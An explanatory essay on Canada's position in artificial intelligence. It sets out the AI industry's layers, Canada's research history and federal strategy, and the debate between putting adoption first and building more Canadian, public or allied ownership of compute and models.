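# Canada in the global AI race: using AI and owning it

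## Using AI and owning it: the layers of the industry and Canada's history in them

Canada's standing in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on whether one measures how much Canadians use the technology or how much of it they own. AI here means mainly generative AI, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data and then produces answers, documents, pictures or computer code on request. An accountant in Calgary can use it every working day, but her chatbot probably comes from a company in California. It runs in an American cloud company's data centre, on chips that another American company designed and a Taiwanese factory made. Canada may supply only the electricity and the internet connection.

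Most countries get most of their technology this way. Canadians disagree about whether AI is a special case.

### The layers

The AI industry is built in layers, each running on the ones beneath it, so a firm that owns one layer still depends on whoever owns the rest.

Electricity is the bottom layer. A large AI data centre can draw as much power as a city, so people in the industry describe its size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) instead of floor space. Canada is strong in this layer. More than 83 percent of its electricity comes from renewable and low-emission sources, mainly hydro, nuclear and wind, according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, drawn up in 2026 by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. Cold weather also lowers the cost of cooling. But ISED acknowledges that little power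 is available today for very large projects and that Canada will need to double its electricity infrastructure by 2050.

The chips that do AI's arithmetic are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), almost all of which are made outside Canada. MacMillan writes in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, a critique of federal policy, that American companies, led by Nvidia, hold 80 to 95 percent of the data-centre GPU market. Canadian firms supply other hardware. Hypertec, in Montréal, assembles servers, and Celestica and Ranovus make equipment that goes into servers or connects them.

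Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out time on them, so a hospital or a start-up does not have to buy its own machines. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, include Microsoft, Amazon and Google and rent out computing power worldwide. Canada has smaller operators, among them eStruxture, Denvr and ThinkOn, and its telephone companies run the networks that connect them. ISED describes the country's current AI data centres and cloud services as "largely foreign-owned and controlled". Even Canadian operators can depend on foreign-owned chip suppliers. In May 2025 Bell Canada announced a "sovereign" AI network with Groq, an American chip company that then offered an alternative to Nvidia, as its exclusive supplier for running models. Seven months later, according to MacMillan, Nvidia absorbed Groq in a deal worth about US$20 billion.

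Models are the layer above the data centres. A developer trains a model by running data through thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of internal numbers called parameters. Anyone with access can then ask it questions. Canada has Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, and LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that researches AI with safety built in.

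Applications turn a model into a tool for a particular job, and many Canadian firms work at this layer. Clio makes software for law offices, Ada automates customer service, and Sanctuary AI builds robots. Croptimistic, in Saskatoon, maps soil so that farmers can put fertiliser where it will help. Yet ISED reports that most small Canadian companies that build AI products train, test and run them on foreign clouds. A Canadian application therefore often depends on three or four layers that others own.

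The last layer is the people, firms, hospitals and governments that use AI. Their uptake is called adoption, and an adoption rate means little without knowing whom the survey counted and over what period. The figure federal ministers quote most, 12 percent, is the share of businesses that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. It excludes personal use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe.

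### Frontier, middle power, sovereign

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. These models trail the American leaders by some months.

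Whether Canada has a frontier developer depends on the definition. ISED counts Cohere as one of the very few frontier companies in the world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter test in California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Outside estimates as of July 2026 put both Cohere and the French company Mistral below that threshold. The stricter definition is better, even though training compute is only a proxy for ability and a clever developer can do more with less. The threshold is fixed while the leading companies train with more and more compute, so a developer that has not yet reached it is unlikely to be level with them.

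That makes Canada a middle power in AI, a country with wealth and influence but no leading frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues write that each such country has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Djuric (2026) reported in *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* that Prime Minister Mark Carney's government would like to lead the group.

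Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Sovereign compute, strictly, is compute that sits in Canada, that Canadians own and run, and that only Canadian law governs. Federal programmes use "sovereign" more loosely. In January 2026, Ottawa invited proposals for data centres of more than 100 MW (ISED, *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*). Officials were to weigh ownership, control, the location of data and the use of Canadian vendors alongside energy supply and financing, according to the law firm Torys (2026). A later Torys (2026) note reports that bidders for the planned public supercomputer must show Canadian ownership "or legally enforceable control", so a foreign-owned facility with the right contract might qualify. Bidders must also say how they will "prioritize" keeping data in Canada.

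Even the strict definition leaves out where the hardware comes from. For this reason, MacMillan would drop "sovereign" from the name of the federal compute programme. As he reads it, the programme tests for Canadian ownership, law, location and networks but ignores the American and Taiwanese supply chain on which every Canadian data centre relies. Dropping the word goes too far if sovereignty comes in degrees. MacMillan himself grants that no country controls the whole stack and that Canadian ownership gives real protection against foreign demands for data. But he is right that putting a data centre in Canada does not settle who controls what is inside it.

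### From research to compute

Canadian public money backed the ideas behind today's AI decades before companies could sell products based on them. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings researchers together across universities, set up an AI group in 1983 (Smith, 2017, *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence*). Geoffrey Hinton joined it in 1987, soon after moving from the United States to the University of Toronto. He worked on artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connections strengthen or weaken as the program processes examples. Most computer scientists doubted that neural networks would ever be very useful, and funding dried up during periods known as "AI winters".

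In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and several colleagues persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on the method now called deep learning. Hinton led the programme for ten years. Its first summer school, in 2005, took 28 participants, and more than 2,700 people have attended since (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The method worked once computers became fast enough, and nearly all current AI uses it.

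Richard Sutton, at the University of Alberta, took a different approach. With the American computer scientist Andrew Barto, he developed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a signal that rewards good results. Amii's *Rich Sutton awarded A.M. Turing Award for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives ChatGPT as an example of the two approaches combined. OpenAI trained a large neural network and then refined it by reinforcement learning, using human judgements as the reward. The prizes came late. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Sutton and Barto received their Turing Award in March 2025.

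Foreign ownership of AI research in Canada had begun well before that. Google bought Hinton's start-up, DNNresearch, in 2013 (CIFAR, *Geoffrey Hinton*). In 2017 Sutton co-founded a laboratory in Alberta for DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary. It was DeepMind's first outside its home country, according to *AI's architect* (MacPherson, 2025). Facebook opened a laboratory in Montréal the same year, and DeepMind opened an office there too.

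At the time this looked like success, and it did give graduates jobs in Canada, though with Google or Facebook. Amii's executive director, Cameron Schuler, told Smith that the institute had trained students for 15 years but "we haven't had places for them to go in Canada". But Bengio expected AI to put people out of work, and thought governments could afford to help them only if some of the new wealth arose at home. "Canada needs to be a leader not just scientifically but also industrially," he said.

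The federal government responded in 2017 mostly by funding research. The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which CIFAR describes as the first national plan of its kind, put C$125 million over five years into research chairs, students and three institutes: Mila in Montréal, which Bengio then directed; the Vector Institute in Toronto, which Hinton co-founded; and Amii in Edmonton, where Sutton is a fellow. A second phase, with C$443.8 million from the 2021 budget, added help for businesses and work on technical standards, as ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets out, but little of the money in either phase went to hardware.

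By then hardware had become scarce, as models had grown until training a leading one took more chips than any university could afford. *The State of AI in Canada* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Canada ranks first in the G7 for AI papers per head but had about 0.7 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2023, the lowest share in the group. In April 2024 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's office announced a C$2.4 billion package, including C$2 billion for compute. That December the compute money became the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides it between support for commercial data centres, public supercomputers and a fund that helps smaller firms pay for computing time. The federal budget for 2026 proposes financial backing for 500 MW of domestic capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre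 of Canada's technology* (2026).

Carney launched a broader plan, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Its three aims are trust, opportunity and sovereignty. Trust covers privacy and online-safety laws, testing of AI models and agreements with allies. Opportunity covers training, jobs and help for businesses that want to use AI, with a target of 60 percent of businesses using it by 2034. Sovereignty covers compute, data, researchers and Canadian AI companies, including a large public supercomputer.

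The plan puts adoption at the centre and treats ownership as a condition for adoption to bring benefits. This lets it avoid choosing between them in principle, but the choice comes back in the details. On infrastructure, Ottawa's build-partner-buy approach is to build at home where possible, and otherwise to partner with trusted allies or buy what the market offers. In his launch speech, which the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy* reproduces, Carney made this a strict sequence, with buying from abroad "only after exhausting these options". The written plan is less strict and allows buying "when appropriate". ISED expects hyperscalers to supply much of the 5.5 GW that it thinks commercial users in Canada will need by 2030.

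### What a single ranking hides

News coverage often describes AI as a global race, and Canada's position in it depends on what is measured. According to ISED, Canada ranks 15th in the world for individual use of AI, 5th for venture capital going into AI firms, and 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), announcing the same plan, placed Canada "among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale". The two statements about use are consistent if the slow adopters are businesses, which readers can learn only from the plan itself.

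Averaging scores for use and ownership hides the difference between them. Suppose an index scores countries out of 100 on each and weights the two equally. A country with 90 for use and 10 for ownership gets 50, and so does a country with 10 for use and 90 for ownership, although they have opposite problems and need opposite policies. A country can also move up the ranking without owning more AI. If every Canadian business bought an American AI subscription tomorrow, Canada's score for use would rise sharply and it would beat its 2034 target eight years early, but it would own no more AI than it does today and would send more money abroad.

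People who would put adoption first can accept that outcome. They think most of the gain from a technology as general as AI goes to whoever uses it well, so Canada should get the best tools into its clinics, farms and offices, whoever makes them, and spend its limited money on skills. People who want Canada to own more reply that a user with no stake has to pay the owners, follow their rules and risk losing the service. They want Canadian companies, publicly owned models or systems shared with allies, even at a higher price.

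Five questions divide them, and evidence bears on each:

- How much do Canadians really use AI? If use is already wide and deep, a push for adoption has less left to win.
- Who owns the compute, the models and the patents? Dependence on a dozen competing suppliers is a smaller worry than dependence on two or three.
- Can a foreign government or company cut off access, and how quickly could Canadians switch to something else?
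- Who gets the money? Economists speak of value capture, the share of the gain from a technology that a given firm or country keeps. Canada could use AI heavily and still end up as an input supplier, a country that provides the talent, research, data, electricity or sites while the products and most of the profits belong to others. Cohen warns of a version of this when he writes that Canada risks becoming a "research supplier".
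- Can Canada afford to build? A strong case for owning AI is of little use if the price of a competitive model is beyond a country of about 40 million people, or if the model is out of date by the time it is ready.

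## The case for putting adoption first

People who would put adoption first mostly accept that Canada owns little of the AI it uses, since a country can make good use of AI it has bought. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, advises Canada and the United Kingdom to leave the pursuit of human-level AI to the superpowers and to use narrower tools in farms, shipyards and hospitals. Leicht and Ball (2026) are more ambitious in *The Race Worth Winning*. They think middle powers could lead the world in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments, though not in building it.

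The economics behind this combines a reading of history, an estimate of how much inventors earn, and a textbook result about trade.

### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Economists class AI with steam, electricity and computers as a general-purpose technology. Many industries can use such a technology, and it keeps improving, but its full benefits come only when people invent other things to go with it, which is slow. Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, describes how this happened with electricity in *Replace, Reimagine, Recombine* (Blit, 2025). When Thomas Edison opened generating stations in New York and London in 1882, a typical factory ran on one steam engine that turned a long shaft, with a belt from the shaft to every machine. Owners who first switched to electricity replaced the engine with one large motor, kept the shaft and gained little. About two decades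 later, Henry Ford and others gave each workstation its own motor, so they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Ford needed about 400 hours of labour to build a car in 1909 and about 65 in 1915. The economic historian Paul David found that electric factories did not lift American manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, four decades after the first power stations.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, bases his theory of national power, the diffusion thesis, on histories like this one. He argues that a country pulls ahead of its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than they do, wherever the original breakthrough came from. He discusses the cases in an interview, Schneider's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. Britain's many ordinary mechanics, who could fit iron machinery into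 any trade, did more than James Watt to make it the first country to industrialise. Germany was strong in advanced chemicals before 1914, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading interchangeable parts from one industry to the next, helped by universities across the country that trained practical mechanical engineers. The Soviet Union had more science doctorates and higher research spending than the United States but then failed to computerise. Japan took much of the market for consumer electronics and some chip components in the 1980s and reached about 90 percent of American productivity. Ding thinks it stalled in the 1990s partly because it trained too few software engineers to put computers into the rest of its economy, though he grants that fiscal and monetary policy also mattered.

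For AI, he would therefore train large numbers of average engineers who can adapt existing models to particular industries. He would also give small firms computing time and vouchers for learning new methods.

Putting adoption first suits Canada's economy. According to *Canada Doesn't Need to Win the AI Race* (Dippel, 2026), organisations with fewer than 250 employees provide 69 percent of Canadian jobs, a larger share than in Germany, France or the United States. Most of these organisations have never hired a data scientist. Dippel, who works with executives on AI projects, finds that many firms buy chatbot licences, send staff on a course and believe they have adopted AI. The large gains come later, when a firm turns a successful prompt into an automatic process, in which its own software passes work to the model and acts on the answer. Dippel wants the federal LIFT programme, worth C$500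 million, to reward firms for redesigning work rather than for the number of licences they buy.

Ding's history supports only part of the case. It shows that invention without diffusion is not enough, as Canada already knows from its Turing Award-winning research, but not that diffusion without ownership is enough, because the winners usually owned much of the technology as well. American companies made the processors and operating systems that American offices adopted faster than Japanese offices did. Canada's electrification is a closer comparison. Much of the equipment came from the Canadian subsidiaries of General Electric and Westinghouse, and Canada grew rich with it anyway. But Ontario set up a public power commission in 1906, in part so that its manufacturers would not depend on private owners for current, and a factory owned its motors once it had paid for them. A firm that uses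 a frontier model usually rents it, and the supplier can change the model, the price or the terms.

### How much inventors keep

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates how much of the benefit of innovation goes to innovators. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can hold its price and keep the savings as profit, or competition can force the price down so that customers benefit. Nordhaus therefore measured how much profits in American non-farm business rose with productivity between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first. Imitators and newer inventions then reduced that profit by about 20 percent a year, while customers went on paying the lower price. Over the whole life of an innovation, innovators received about 2.2 percent of the total benefit.

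If AI follows the same pattern, a country gives up very little by letting others invent it. The 2.2 percent includes only profit above a normal return, so Canadian subscription fees also send money abroad to pay for the chips, salaries and electricity behind the service. Canada would pay those costs, or higher ones, if it built the model itself.

Blit draws a similar lesson from the internet. Equipment makers such as Cisco and Canada's Nortel did well early on, but most of the value went to firms that used the network to work better and to entrepreneurs who built new businesses on it. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, so he wants Canada to focus on the applications layer and leave chips, clouds and models largely to the foreign companies that already dominate them.

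His own example complicates this, because the businesses he has in mind are Amazon and Facebook. Americans own them, and Canadians have used both heavily for twenty years without receiving much of the profit. Blit sees the problem and wants more Canadian companies like Shopify, which lets anyone open an online shop. So he thinks Canada does need ownership, specifically of the firms at the top of the stack, where entry is cheap.

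### Buying what others make more cheaply

The trade argument goes back to David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that a country can gain from importing even things it could make for itself. Suppose a hundred Canadian engineers could spend a year building either one good model or ten applications for hospitals and farms, while a hundred American engineers could build either five models or twenty applications. The Americans are better at both, but Canadians give up ten applications to build a model and Americans give up only four. If Canadians build applications and trade six of them for a model, they give up six applications instead of ten, and the Americans get six applications instead of the four they could have built in place of the model.

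The economics of AI favour importing even more strongly. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, while serving one more customer costs very little by comparison, so a clinic in Moncton pays a tiny share of the training bill. Companies throughout the industry also specialise, and even the United States imports parts of its AI. One Dutch company, ASML, designs nearly all the machines that make advanced chips, as Jaxson Khan of the University of Toronto's Munk School points out in Research Money's *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*.

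Khan applies this reasoning layer by layer in Policy Options. He accepts Ottawa's build-partner-buy order for data centres, because Canada has the land, energy and skill for them and they are slow to replace. For chips and for the models and applications most Canadians use, he would reverse the order and buy first, because frontier technology advances faster than government purchasing can keep up. "Speed of adoption, not country of origin, is the measure that matters," he writes. He would still have Ottawa and large Canadian firms back Cohere, and would build at home for sensitive public data.

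In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and co-author of *The Race Worth Winning*, warns about national champions. He argues that a government that has put a few hundred million into its own model will be tempted to wait another year when the model disappoints, and then to push its hospitals and civil servants to use it (Leicht). Leicht also co-wrote a plan for the United States to export AI to its allies, so he has a stake in the exporting side. But the danger he describes is real for any government that is both investor and customer.

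### The case as Canadians make it

In Nichols's *Q&A* (2026) for the technology news site BetaKit, Evan Solomon, the federal minister of AI, gave reasons for promoting adoption that have more to do with fairness than growth. He does not want a few early adopters to take the benefits, and he regards AI as a "general-use technology" that government should help everyone reach, as it did with rural broadband and with pencils in schools. He also mentions the CBC, the public broadcaster, but its history supports the case for ownership. Canada could have had radio without it, since American stations already reached most Canadians. Ottawa built the network largely because people such as Graham Spry, who told Parliament in 1932 that the choice was between the state and the United States, wanted Canadians to own what they listened to.

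ISED says that adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians, and it hopes that higher labour productivity will raise GDP by 3 percent, or nearly C$200 billion. But Wyonch (2026) warns in *From Hype to Output* that general-purpose technologies often take decades to produce gains across an economy. Ottawa's emphasis on adoption is also recent. Of the C$2.4 billion it announced in 2024, Blit counts only C$300 million for adoption and for start-ups using AI in traditional industries.

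Other advocates concentrate on control. At a webinar in August 2026, Lawrence Zhang, head of policy at the host, the Centre for Canadian Innovation and Competitiveness, complained that "sovereignty" had become a magic word (Lowey, 2026, *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*). He said people use it to mean data security, keeping systems running, the question of whose courts can demand data, domestic ownership and building up Canadian firms. Each needs its own remedy, and a server in Montréal is a weak substitute for most of those remedies. Khan told the same audience that France and Germany use Microsoft and Google technology under local rules that keep it within their jurisdiction, and that the test of sovereignty is whether a country is free from coercion.

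Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, an American technology-industry group, thought the risks "in most cases, overstated". He said that with good encryption, a foreign government that obtained Canadian files would get only scrambled data. This is true of stored files, but an AI model normally has to work on readable text, so encryption protects patient notes less when a hospital sends them to a foreign model than when it keeps them in a foreign archive. Special chips can shield data during processing, but the hospital then has to trust the chipmaker.

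The European examples also involve more domestic ownership than they seem to. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which licenses Google's cloud technology and sells a protected version of it. That may be a good model for Canada, but it only partly answers the people who want more Canadian ownership.

### Exit plans

In a more careful version of the adoption case, Canada would use foreign models but remain able to stop using them. Bruce Tong, a former banker who made a submission on the subject to a Senate committee, sets out one such version in Policy Options (2026). He would have Ottawa designate certain uses of AI as critical, such as those in hospitals, tax collection, border control and courts. For each, the government would check whether Canada can run or move the system under its own law, whether officials can audit the sensitive data, and whether the service would survive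 a price shock, a cyberattack or the supplier's withdrawal.

An agency could still buy a foreign system that failed the test if it was clearly the best, but it would have to set aside a share of the contract's value to pay for moving off the system. Tong calls this a portability reserve and does not say how large the share should be. Because the rule would apply to Canadian and foreign suppliers alike, he hopes it would avoid the American anger that helped end Canada's digital services tax in 2025.

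An exit plan for a hospital's triage system, for example, would have four parts. The hospital keeps its patient records, instructions to the model and logs of past decisions in standard formats on systems it controls, since a replacement needs all of them. It puts its own software between its staff and the model, so that it can change the model without retraining everyone. It has a contract with another supplier. And it tests the replacement before it needs it, because two models will respond differently to the same instructions, and a prompt tuned for one may work badly on the other. A sensible test would be to run old cases with known outcomes through both models every few months and send a small part of the live work to the spare.

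How much of this a service needs depends on the risk. Leicht separates three. Suppliers may raise prices or quietly offer a worse product, so buyers need to be able to switch between competitors. Suppliers may also ration service when computing power runs short. Since nobody can stockpile AI, buyers then need suppliers with data centres in different places. Finally, suppliers may cut a country off entirely. For that risk, Leicht recommends secure domestic systems for national security, plus a slightly weaker model from a dependable ally as a fallback. A hospital with two American suppliers can switch if one raises its prices, but an order from Washington could cut off both. To guard against that, it needs an open-weight model, or a Canadian or European one, on machines the order cannot reach.

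Tong admits that "a right to exit is worth little if there is nowhere to go." The spare model needs chips and electricity, and the provinces run the electricity systems. He proposes that Ottawa offer them capital and long-term public demand in return for power. If there is no credible deal within 18 months, Ottawa would build just enough trusted capacity to keep essential services running. So even a modest exit plan requires Canada to control some computing power. The plan is also harder to carry out if firms follow Dippel's advice. A firm that uses AI only through a chat window can change supplier in an afternoon, but one that has built a model into forty automatic processes, as he recommends, must test all forty again.

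### When there are few sellers

The main objection to this argument is that Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is an average over half a century of American business, most of it in industries where rivals could copy a good idea within a few years. Frontier AI has three leading American suppliers, and Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. High fixed costs make importing a model much cheaper than building one, but they also keep the number of sellers small. In the Ricardo example, Canada gains by paying six applications for a model, but a seller without rivals could charge nine and a half, which would leave Canada only slightly better off buying than building.

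The size of the problem depends on how much of the gain sellers can keep and for how long. Suppose frontier developers kept 30 percent at first, more than four times Nordhaus's figure. If competition reduced that share as fast as in his data, they would keep about 9 percent over the technology's lifetime. If competition didn't reduce it, they would keep 30 percent. Users would benefit either way, but losing 30 percent of the gain from such an important technology to owners abroad would be a large and permanent loss. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has yet measured the share for AI.

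Supporters of putting adoption first answer that competition among frontier AI developers is fierce. *Chipping In* (Schwanen, 2026), a study for the C.D. Howe Institute, finds little evidence that this competition is weak. It notes that competition authorities in the United States, Britain and Germany looked into the partnerships between big technology companies and AI developers and chose not to act. Blit bases his argument on open-weight models. He writes that economists worry a few model companies could "effectively tax all activity in the layers above", but that free models nearly as good as the best limit how much those companies can charge. He also cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls at least ninefold each year.

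This is a good answer to concerns about price, though Leicht doubts that it will last, because the developers of open-weight models could stop releasing them. Models already downloaded would keep working but become outdated. The answer is poor on access, because competition among three companies does not protect foreign customers when the companies' government decides who may buy. The American order of June 2026 gave that worry some substance. Khan, who favours buying first, told the webinar that he worried less about a sudden switch-off than about Canadians not getting the newest models.

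### What would defeat the argument

Advocates of adoption disagree about how good a model Canada needs. RUSI holds that a model close to the best is good enough for most uses. Leicht expects firms and armies with anything less than the best to lose out, because competition is decided by thin margins. If RUSI is right, open-weight models are a real alternative and dependence is tolerable, but if Leicht is right, Canada must buy from the very few companies at the top. Researchers could test this by comparing similar firms that get new models months apart. If those with late access regularly lose customers and do not win them back, owning little looks much more dangerous. Leicht himself is unsure. In an interview with Reed (2026), he said that a few months' lead in discovering a material matters little if the factory then takes two years, but that faster, more automated production could make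 such leads compound.

Prices would be another sign. If the cost of a fixed quality of AI stopped falling, or open-weight models went from months to years behind the leading ones, the limit on what leading developers can charge would be gone. Changes in the applications layer would also be a sign. Developers of frontier models already sell their own coding tools, and if they move into law, medicine and accounting, the space Blit sees for Canadian firms would shrink.

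The diffusion thesis also assumes that a country which uses a technology well keeps most of the gain at home, as wages and local profits. That held for electricity, but it may hold less well if AI does the work itself, because part of what a Canadian firm used to pay its staff would then go to a supplier abroad, out of reach of Canadian income tax. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary of Leicht and Ball's paper lists, among the paper's open questions, how governments will support citizens when revenue moves from labour to capital and from domestic economies to the countries that build AI.

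The exit plans are the easiest part to check. If Canadian hospitals and tax offices rehearsed a switch and it worked, there would be much less reason to fear being stranded. If the rehearsals failed, or nobody held any, the careful version of the case would be no safer than the careless one. Leicht told Reed that in the worst case, where the very best models matter enormously and Washington proves unreliable, every strategy short of building a frontier model is a bet on something going right. He estimated that building one would cost around US$500 billion over four years, shared among allied countries, and doubted that any treasury would agree to pay its share.

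## The case for owning more: national companies, public models and systems shared with allies

Most people who want Canada to own more of its AI have in mind things such as the servers that hold tax files, the firms that sell software to hospitals, or a model good enough to run a government help line. Few propose spending US$500 billion on a frontier model. They largely agree about what is wrong with using AI that others own, but disagree about whether the owner should be a Canadian company, the Canadian public or a group of allied countries.

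### What a customer lacks

The fear that gets the most attention is foreign coercion. Ottawa has spent almost C$1.3 billion since 2021 on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to CFJC Today, and Amazon hosts some "mission-critical" defence software. To show how suddenly a service can stop, St-Pierre and Karam (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty is the New Sovereignty*, point to Italy, where thousands of businesses lost ChatGPT overnight in 2023. Italy is a poor example of foreign coercion, though, because OpenAI withdrew the service after Italy's own privacy regulator objected. The American order of June 2026 is much closer to what St-Pierre and Karam fear.

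Profits are another concern. Canadian organisations pay more than C$6 billion a year for American-controlled cloud services, according to Joshua van Es in the Maclean's article *Canada Needs Homegrown AI Infrastructure*. Van Es, who works in corporate law and founded a group that promotes Canadian data infrastructure, worries more that foreign firms train medical models on Canadian health and genomic records, patent the results and charge Canadians to use them. He cites an estimate that better domestic access to health data could be worth over C$10 billion a year.

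That estimate supports Van Es's argument less than he thinks, because many of the barriers that keep Canadian researchers from Canadian health data are domestic. The provinces have overlapping privacy laws and underdeveloped systems for moving records between them, according to RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026), a report from the country's largest bank. Canadian-owned servers would not fix this. Van Es's argument is stronger on who owns what people make from the data. The C.D. Howe Institute's *The Path from the Canada Investment Summit to a More Prosperous Canada* describes the same problem in hospitals, where joint purchasing could spread AI through the country's clinics without Canada keeping most of the intellectual property.

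Owners also decide how a system behaves. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give the example of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and some employees wanted to call the police, but the company refused. After the shooting, its representative met the provincial government and did not mention the conversations.

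Parliament could deal with that case without owning anything, by requiring every chatbot company that serves Canadians to report threats. Law is less suited to the many small judgements that go into training a model. For example, GPT-4 described Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed territory. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), that answer helped start a Korean effort to build models at home.

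"Canadian-owned" can be too broad a category. Yew and colleagues trace claims to data sovereignty to 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada asserted them against the federal government. The nations' principles of ownership, control, access and possession, known as OCAP, apply to data about their people whether Amazon or the federal government owns the server.

### Backing Canadian companies

The Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents more than 150 Canadian technology firms, wants companies like its members to own Canada's AI. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry, founded it in 2015 with the investor John Ruffolo. Its chief executive, Patrick Searle, said in December 2025 that Canada must choose whether to be a strategic participant or "a vassal state to global tech giants" (Corporate Knights' *Canada’s innovators have a plan for a more sovereign economy*).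 The council wants Ottawa to promote Canadian platforms and to build Canadian technology into exports of energy, food and resources.

The main tool would be public purchasing. Sonia Sennik, who runs the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab and advised Ottawa on its AI strategy, would like the government to replace grants with contracts and become a "strategic first customer", according to The Logic. A grant helps a firm build a product, while a contract also gives it revenue, a trial under real conditions and a customer that reassures other buyers.

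BrainBox AI, a Montréal company that used AI to run heating and cooling in buildings, shows what can happen without such customers. Its former head, Sam Ramadori, has said it was hard to sell to Canadians, and the large air-conditioning company Trane Technologies eventually bought it. Louis Têtu of the Québec software firm Coveo told The Logic that governments have often failed to consider Canadian suppliers properly.

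Trade law also pushes Ottawa towards purchasing. The Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) bars a government from requiring a company to use computing facilities on its territory as a condition of doing business there. Canada's Pacific trade pact has a similar rule but makes an exception for legitimate public policy, which CUSMA does not, as RBC points out. CUSMA still leaves room for national security, some financial regulation and the federal government's own purchases. So Ottawa can insist that its tax records be kept on a server in Canada but probably cannot order a retailer to keep its records there. Even purchasing has limits. Janice Stein, the founding director of the Munk School, told a webinar that World Trade Organization commitments make it complicated to favour domestic firms (Research Money). In March 2026 the US Trade Representative listed Canada's sovereign computing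 programme as a trade barrier.

Taxpayers would pay for this version through grants and higher prices on government contracts. The cost depends on how widely the preference for Canadian suppliers is adopted. Suppose, for illustration, that Canadian suppliers charged a quarter more than American ones. Ottawa spends roughly C$300 million a year with the three big American cloud companies, so moving all of it would cost about C$75 million a year extra. If every Canadian organisation moved its cloud spending, the extra cost would be C$1.5 billion a year, and private firms would bear most of it.

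The smaller sum is easy to afford but may not build much of an industry. RBC's researchers think what the big banks buy over the next two years could decide whether a Canadian cloud sector reaches commercial size. Van Es wants federal innovation money to go to Canadian-owned providers such as ThinkOn, but calls the plan a gamble and thinks Canada is unlikely to catch up fully.

Ottawa has no legal definition of a Canadian technology company, and Daniel Perry, the council's director of federal affairs, wants one (Lowey (2025), in *Economic sovereignty and supporting Canadian businesses must be top priorities*). A definition would help, but BrainBox would have met almost any definition until Trane bought it. Element AI, once Montréal's best-known AI start-up, was likewise sold to the American software company ServiceNow. Without terms that survive a sale, such as a right for Ottawa to keep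 running the software or to recover its money, years of preferential contracts can raise the price that a foreign buyer pays the founders.

### Public models

Schneier and Sanders would like universities and public agencies to build and run a model as infrastructure, like a water system, and to publish it for anyone to use. They would not rely on Canadian companies, because these also work for their shareholders. They imagine the model sorting radiology scans, tutoring children in the provincial curriculum and matching job seekers to government programmes.

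They would pay for it by redirecting Ottawa's C$2 billion compute strategy, which they suspect could become "a passthrough to investment in American Big Tech". For example, Ottawa committed C$240 million to support Cohere's use of a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. The American firm CoreWeave operates the centre, so part of the money goes to a US company, apart from any spending on chips. OpenAI has also lobbied federal officials about its "OpenAI for Countries" programme, which it describes as coordinated with the US government.

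Their example for Canada is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. The Swiss government helped pay for it, and the developers used an existing supercomputer and hydroelectric power. They published the code, the training data and the parameters. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, perhaps a hundredth as many as the largest commercial models. Institutions in Australia, Germany and Singapore also run it.

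Schneier and Sanders put it a year or two behind the leading commercial models and think this is good enough for the vast majority of uses. They may be right about summarising documents or answering questions about benefits. But the best models of late 2026 can finish software work that takes a skilled person a day or more, which the models of two years earlier could not, so the gap matters a great deal in the jobs where AI is changing fastest. The gap also widens every month until someone trains a successor. A public model therefore needs permanent funding, which a single payment of C$2 billion would not provide.

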